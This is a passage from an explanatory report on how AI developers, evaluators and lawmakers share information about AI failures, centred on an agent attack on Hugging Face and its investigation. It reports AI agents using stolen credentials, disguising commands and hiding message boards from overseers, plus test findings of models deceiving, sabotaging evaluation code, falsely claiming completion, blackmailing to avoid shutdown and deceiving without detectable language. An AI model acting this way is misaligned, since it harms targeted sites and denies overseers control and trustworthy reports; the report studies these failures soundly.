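or 100 hours, to read it once. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

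Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying to them but could not rule it out. A rival company's model might have been more neutral, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's raw transcripts to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's computers would have avoided both problems, though it might have been less capable of the analysis.

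### The locked model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal-only model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not run it. OpenAI wrote that after the incident "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This is stricter than a project clearance, which lets the people on the project study what they have built.

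A developer has reasons to restrict access to a model that has just led a break-in. Agents running on it might do the same again, and a thief who copied it could use it for hacking. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its research methods, since it removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' report.

As a result, nobody can now put the model back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it behaves differently. When Anthropic did this with its own models, it had to revise its first diagnosis. The account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face relies heavily on what the agents wrote at the time, and it could contain a similar mistake.

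In late July, shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, and it got less than it asked for. The Decoder reports that the list included the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar incidents, and that METR expected the investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI could probably still allow part of this. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the model, and a few investigators could run it on computers with no outside connection, which would keep most of the protection.

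### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to let METR spend eight weeks reviewing break-ins by Anthropic's models, with the option of an extension. METR could look at records from outside the incident dates, and Anthropic's staff were free to share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, which it calls "employee-like access", in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

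*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

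| | Four companies, early 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, incident review and October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One-month assessment window | Six days on site | Eight weeks for the incidents, extendable |
| Scope | Risks from agents used inside the companies | Seven questions about one attack | The break-ins, then wider risks and practices |
| Records | Confidential information the companies supplied | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Records beyond the dates of the break-ins |
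| Access to the model | Each company's most capable internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Roughly the tools Anthropic's risk staff have |
| Questioning staff | Staff supplied information for the assessment | Nine researchers, in some depth | Staff may share confidential information |
| Redaction | Any confidential information about the company | Any confidential information | Narrow categories fixed in advance |

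METR does not seem to have published its findings on the break-ins yet. The best evidence of what close access to Anthropic can produce is a different METR study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

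That study started two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, and Anthropic could redact anything confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The investigators at OpenAI reported no important redactions that they had not mentioned. They could publish most of what mattered there, although they saw much less than METR saw at Anthropic.

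Close access let METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and the private one contained information that no outsider could have learned from public documents. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. The two estimates differ only slightly, but the public wording made readers too confident that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

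### Who sets the terms

Critics object to calling investigations like these independent. OpenAI invited the investigators, agreed on the questions with them, supplied the data and could redact the result. A company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time, and meanwhile it gets credit for openness. One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to more. This adds expertise but would also make a harsh evaluator easier to replace. Some critics want a body with the legal power to investigate, like those that examine air crashes.

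The outside investigators at OpenAI knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and METR acknowledges that this affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators still stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI's staff as very forthcoming.

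OpenAI influenced the investigation mostly by leaving questions out of scope, and critics have a stronger case about that than about the findings. There is no sign that OpenAI got the investigators to change a finding, and they published plenty that was embarrassing, including agents' admissions that the attack was out of bounds. Outsiders have now established fairly well what OpenAI's agents did during one week in July, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why the company took so long to notice.

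Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in the November study were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Such redactions protect Anthropic's business, but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could also support them on safety grounds. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

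A month later, Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, published a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). It argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's conclusions alone. Companies do not make standard claims that someone could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

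The comparison with banks has a serious weakness. A bank examiner checks the accounts against established rules, so a good result has a fairly definite meaning. When METR judges that a risk is low, other experts can't tell whether they would agree unless they see what METR saw. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

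### What a shared investigator can't pass on

In mid-August METR had staff working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigator who sees inside rival companies can tell whether a failure comes from one developer's methods or is common to several. OpenAI can't do this alone, because it doesn't have Anthropic's transcripts. The investigator can also learn about a warning sign at one company and recognise it at another.

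Several people at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR added that other companies' agents had reportedly done the same, and linked to the AI Security Institute's incident report. METR could make that comparison publicly because the institute had already published its findings. If the second case had come from another developer's private files, METR would probably have needed that developer's permission to mention it.

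An investigator bound in this way can still use what it knows to ask better questions. It might ask a second company, without explaining why, whether that company's agents can write to a shared software server. But a specific question can itself reveal some of what the investigator knows, and a busy engineer who doesn't know the reason for it may not check carefully.

Removing a company's name protects its identity less than it did for INPO, whose members included 26 utilities. The Frontier Risk Report includes only four companies, so any one of them could read about an anonymous incident and rule itself out, leaving three candidates. The description would also have to omit other identifying details, such as those about the company's software and training, and each omission would make the warning harder to use.

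The companies could prepare for urgent cases by signing access agreements that let the investigator tell other developers what behaviour to search for, without naming the developer where it was found or waiting for that developer's approval. The developer could be embarrassed if a rival guessed its identity, but the warning would probably put few of its training secrets at risk.

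## Sharing between competing developers

Developers can also warn each other without going through an investigator. So far they have given most warnings through public announcements, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Since 2025 they have also tried more deliberate arrangements, with modest results.

### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models and later published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to customers. OpenAI (2025) reports that it accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public interface, and that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests.

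The tests most closely related to alignment failure were 13 artificial situations that tempted a model to deceive someone. In one, the model got an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. In another, it was working on the code for an evaluation, and its research funding depended on a low score, so it had a reason to sabotage the code. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least often, and the two companies' models performed almost equally overall. OpenAI had designed nearly all the situations to expose deception by its own smaller reasoning models, so the comparison may favor Claude.

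When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this openly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 often deceived without using any language associated with lying. Monitoring software that looks for explicit plans would therefore probably miss more deception in a model like Opus 4. Knowing this could help anyone who monitors models, and OpenAI could tell Anthropic about it without either company revealing how it trains its models.

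In other tests, which asked factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. The Claude models also seemed slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting one set of attempts to extract harmful answers. But OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. A rival that had received only the scores would have overestimated the gap.

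*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes an automated investigator that examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. The summary reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users plan terrorist attacks or develop biological weapons. It also reports that models from both companies would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, all the models except o3 had some problem with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

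It is hard to find anything in these results that the developer's own tests had clearly missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, and it had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April for excessive flattery. It did credit Anthropic with testing less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". The exercise is therefore better evidence that the two companies' tests agree than that a rival will catch what a developer overlooks. (A company also has little reason to announce that its competitor found something new.)

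Anthropic's argument for sharing findings applies beyond this one trial. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, the company said that designing a test scenario involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space". That seems right, and it suggests the benefit would grow if more companies took part or repeated the tests on each new model.

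OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently not repeated their tests of each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to a second round in 2026, before that summer's incidents. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that article, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercially available models but not to unreleased ones. Both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

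The companies dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage, "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests some possible obstacles: a tester could use the answers it collects for distillation, or a company could receive a written warning that a court would later hold against it. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI and has proposed something similar, said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had warned about it.

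Distillation seems a weak explanation, since the tests would have covered only models already on sale. Commercial friction did not prevent the 2025 exercise either. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Liability is a more plausible obstacle, because a company that never receives a warning cannot be accused of ignoring it, though a court might also think badly of a company that refused to let anyone test its models.

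A second round of cross-testing would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an internal-only model, which the proposed terms excluded, and Anthropic's testers would have had no shared server like the one the agents used for their messages. Cross-testing is best at finding faults that appear wherever a model runs.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement on sharing information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* lists the four founders as signatories. Amazon and Meta had also joined the Forum by March 2025 and may have signed too.

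Broadly, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a threat is an attempt to exploit one. Capability advances are new abilities that could make a model dangerous. The Forum's list of worrying capabilities includes "model autonomy", so the agreement covers at least some of what a company would need to know about models acting on their own. But it does not appear to cover ways to prevent or correct such behaviour.

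It is also unclear whether an alignment failure would fit any of the categories. When OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May 2026, nobody outside was attacking the company, and writing a note is not a new ability. A manager could have justified sharing the news by calling it a sign of model autonomy, or justified withholding it by arguing that it fitted none of the categories.

The Forum is meant to be a trusted intermediary between the companies. Its wider aims include sharing information with governments, academics and civil society, but this does not entitle them to see what the companies exchange under the agreement. The companies have not made clear how binding the commitment is or what happens to a member that does not share information.

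Little is known about how companies use the channel, partly because it is confidential. The events of July 2026 do not suggest that it was working well as a warning system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the agreement, but Anthropic got its warning from a public announcement and Google apparently got its warning from Irregular. The Forum could not have passed on a warning about the message board in June, because OpenAI's security leaders did not know about the board.

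The German wiki is a better test, because OpenAI knew about it before the press did. The company may have told other developers privately, but there is no public sign that it did. Its excuse that the industry lacked a disclosure standard suggests it did not think the Forum's agreement provided one.

Outside ratings are not much help in judging how well AI companies share information with each other. The AI Safety Index, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, grades companies on information sharing, but the grade mostly reflects what they tell the public and governments. A developer could therefore score well without telling its rivals anything.

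### A standards body without a regulator

After the summer's incidents, the companies became more willing to be seen cooperating. By mid-August all the frontier developers had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

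One product of these talks is a plan for an industry standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that discussions were under way before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

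The companies modeled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but the resemblance is limited. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight at first, but they decided to go ahead without it after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has yet set out what the new body could do to a member that broke its rules.

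INPO also began as a voluntary body, but it had a regulator and an insurer behind it. Without similar pressure, an AI standards body might be able to do no more than embarrass a careless member. Bill Gates and others have objected that self-regulation is not enough. Ehsan raises a different concern, that leading companies could certify each other in ways that keep smaller competitors out without making anyone safer.

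How well the plan would catch failures depends largely on who would receive the incident reports. If the reports went only to the authority's staff, they could compare them and warn everyone, much as INPO does. If each company merely agreed to publish reports in a standard format, the main gain would be consistency. The published accounts of the plan leave this unclear. They also list only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, although Meta's model had broken into a company in the same series of tests.

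The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the authority's target launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. In early December, the authority was still a plan, but its target date had not passed.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so competing companies have to be careful about what they agree on. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, but they usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effects.

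The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei, whose September essay urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that safety work does not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press. Lehane also told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver.

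On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Although the suit doesn't concern companies warning each other of failures, it gives their lawyers a reason to be nervous about any meeting between rivals.

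In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition is dangerous. An agreement between AI developers to delay new models could face the same objection, even if the companies sincerely wanted to improve safety.

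Competitors can also use the sharing of safety technology as cover for agreeing not to compete on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an arrangement to share pollution-control technology to avoid competing over it, delaying cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A regulator could reasonably worry that AI developers who meet to discuss failures will also agree on how little safety work each has to do.

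Warning competitors about a specific failure seems much easier to defend under antitrust law than sharing release plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. "Check whether your agents can write to a shared software server" is similarly technical, and a company could send that warning without adding "We will not release our next model before March."

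This probably explains why specialists see little need for an exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about one in November 2026, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough, since the main problem may be that lawyers are unsure what the law allows and so advise against sharing. At the CIA and the FBI, fear of breaking a rule also stopped exchanges that the rule allowed.

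Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would protect companies that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in an article reprinted by Claims Journal, that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill. In September, Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

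### Why a company might keep safety work to itself

If the law permits most warnings, the larger obstacle may be that companies do not want to give them. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists possible motives and notes that some are speculative. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice. It may expect stricter laws and hope to comply before its rivals can. If it discovers a safety technique that is too expensive to use, publishing it could lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

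The essay also gives more mundane reasons, which it suggests may explain most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and a small engineering improvement may not seem worth the effort. Some findings, such as a reliable way to make a model ignore its safeguards, should stay private at least until someone has fixed the problem. Published descriptions of misbehaving models could also end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave.

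Current and former employees disagree about how often commercial motives keep safety research from being published. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was not published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company did publish most of its research relevant to the gravest risks, but that colleagues might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. An Anthropic researcher said staff there were generally free to publish, though teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

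A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. If this is typical, warning signs are harder to publish when they would help others most, because nobody has a solution yet.

The best evidence of deliberate hoarding comes from another industry. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who worked on self-driving cars and reported in April 2025 that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. One called data "the new gold". Self-driving car companies may have a stronger motive to hoard than AI developers, since customers will not buy a car that crashes, whereas few people choose a chatbot by how its maker's internal agents behave. Protecting a technical lead is therefore a weaker reason for an AI developer to hide a failure,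 and its main motive is likely to be avoiding embarrassment or legal risk.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why goodwill may not be enough. Suppose four companies each have one failure to report. Reporting it costs a company 3 units in bad publicity and legal exposure, and saves each of the other three companies 2 units because they can avoid the same failure. If all four report, each one gains

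3 × 2 − 3 = 3 units.

But a company that stays silent while the others report gains 6, so each is better off staying silent whatever the others do. If they all stay silent, they all gain nothing.

An agreement can solve this only if its members can tell who is breaking it, and a company with a hidden failure looks just like a company without one. INPO addresses this problem by sending inspectors to every plant. The Forum has no publicly known equivalent. It would also help if reporting did less harm to the company that reports. In the example, a company would still prefer silence if a report reduced its payoff by only 1 unit, but the temptation would be much smaller, and a modest sense of duty or fear of exposure could outweigh it. A private warning to other developers harms the company less than a press release, but it doesn't alert the owners of websites that the agents might have attacked.

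Staff sometimes get around these incentives by talking to friends at other companies. In the essay, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff says that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This may help companies whose employees live in the same city, but it is an unreliable way to raise an alarm. It is also risky for the employee, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal over a shared safety document shows.

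### Could sharing speed up a race?

A more basic objection is that companies behave less safely when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes this case with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum *m*, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level.

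A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with *e* = 1 and *m* = 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning and would put the prize at risk.

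Now suppose both capabilities are public. The team that is behind has nothing to lose, so it would give up all its safety if that let it win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 42%.

The table gives the general rules for *n* teams, with a maximum safety level of 1, and the resulting chance of disaster for two teams under different conditions.

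| What a team knows | Winner's safety level | *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *m* ÷ (*n* × *e*) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own, *x* | *x* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *e*) | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's, with a lead of *d* | *d* ÷ *e* | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The safest case, in which teams know neither, is not available to AI companies, which already know a good deal about their own progress. They can only choose whether to keep that knowledge private or share it, and the effect of sharing depends on the conditions. Sharing raises the risk in the first example, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the third. It can lower the risk because a team that knows only its own capability has to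 guard against a strong rival that may not exist, while a leader that can see it is well ahead can take more care.

The model also leaves out the main reason for sharing failures, which is that companies learn from them. In the model, teams know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster, but real developers do not. Anthropic, for example, did not know that its models were breaking into companies until it looked. A report of a rival's failure can show a developer that its own safety level is lower than it believed.

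Such reports could also lower the cost of safety, because a company would not have to discover each problem itself. Halving that cost has the same effect in the model as doubling *m*. With *e* = 1, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 67% chance of disaster when *m* = 1. If shared reports halved the cost of safety but also revealed both teams' exact capabilities, the chance would drop to 42%. Halving is a generous assumption, and a report that revealed a lot about capability but very little about safety could still do harm.

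Nick Bostrom, one of the model's creators, later argued that the race argument applies only to some kinds of openness. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that publishing source code and scientific results, and possibly capabilities, could narrow the gap between the leader and its pursuers. The leader might then be unable to pause for safety without losing the race. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures is plausibly good even in the long run, which suggests that companies should generally share reports of failures.

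But the two categories overlap. Training models on human feedback began as a way to make them behave as people intended, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A failure report can also reveal capabilities. Anyone who read how OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet learned something about how good the agents were at hacking. A rival might respond by checking its own servers, trying to catch up, or both.

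Developers can reduce this problem by choosing which details to include. For example, news that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold would help a competitor decide whether to hurry, so the racing argument applies to it. The competitor could search its own transcripts for secret message boards without that news.

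## Laws that require incident reports

No agreement between developers requires a company to report a failure it would rather keep quiet. Several governments have begun to require reports of some failures, and they can draw on half a century of experience with incident reporting in aviation.

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, when its crew descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly, and confusion over air traffic terminology. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. The crew reported the ambiguous chart through United's new anonymous reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots and notified the US regulator,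 the Federal Aviation Administration. But the industry had no accepted way to get such a warning to every airline quickly, and the TWA crew had not received it.

### How aviation reporting works

The FAA announced a national reporting system in May 1975. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

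Anyone who works in aviation can send in a report, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, though airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568 reports received in March 1996. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter to clear up details before they remove names and anything else that could identify the person. Reports of accidents and crimes don't get this protection, so nearly all the reports in the system concern near misses and hazards.

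The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a pilot's violation from another source, it will still not impose a fine or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

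When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts people who can do something about it. Its 1996 alerts included one about a failed autopilot part in a Boeing 747 and one about confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. Everyone else can read a monthly bulletin or search the reports. In the reporting system's first twenty years, NASA processed more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity, and issued more than 2,500 alerts. NASA also says the system has saved lives, which is plausible but hard to measure.

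### What the AI laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
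- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Lawmakers amended the bill so that some categories applied only to incidents that caused harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

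New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. Its reportable events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word, and legislators won back a few stricter provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories of incident as California's law.

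The Illinois General Assembly copied the categories too in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such audit requirement for frontier models. The auditors will check whether a company follows its published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. They could find a weak escalation procedure before it fails, though the law does not require them to investigate particular incidents.

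The European Union's AI Act covers much more, requiring developers to report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure that their model caused or is reasonably suspected of causing, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers then have to keep updating the report and explain the root cause. The EU's duties took effect in August 2025, but officials could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future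 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | As in California | Not by themselves |
| Internal testing | Covered, except deception that a test was designed to provoke | As in California | As in California | Covered for models on the EU market, less clear for internal-only models |
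| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
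| Trade secrets | Companies may redact what they publish, and the state leaves secrets out of its summary | As in California | As in California, but auditors see unredacted versions | Confidentiality rules bind the officials |
| What other developers learn | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No routine sharing of lessons |

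Other developers may learn little even from a report that meets the American definition. On California's form, a company must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use. It can do this without revealing its training methods, but it can also leave the failure unexplained. The public cannot request the reports. The state's yearly summary combines incidents and omits anything that would compromise trade secrets, so it may have to be very vague if only one company has reported an incident. The summary is also slow to appear. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, whereas a California summary covering July would not be due until the following January.

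The states also restrict access to reports within their own offices. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to limit reports on internal use to "only personnel with a specific need to know", and Illinois uses nearly the same words. This makes sense as protection against theft, since the office will hold sensitive material from several competing companies. But if each official sees only one company's file, nobody can notice that two companies have the same fault. The laws allow an official to be assigned to compare all the files, but do not require it.

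### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

That reading seems defensible on the wording of the law. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this counts only if someone dies or is injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The deception category comes closest, because some agents disguised the commands they had run. The exclusion for evaluations may not apply, since the test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would have had to show that the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's monitoring and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

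The New York and Illinois laws would probably lead to the same result, because they use the same categories. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. EU rules have no billion-dollar threshold, so a break-in at one company can qualify as a cybersecurity breach or as serious harm to property. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sold to customers, took part in the attack, so OpenAI could not have relied on the argument that the rules exclude internal-only models.

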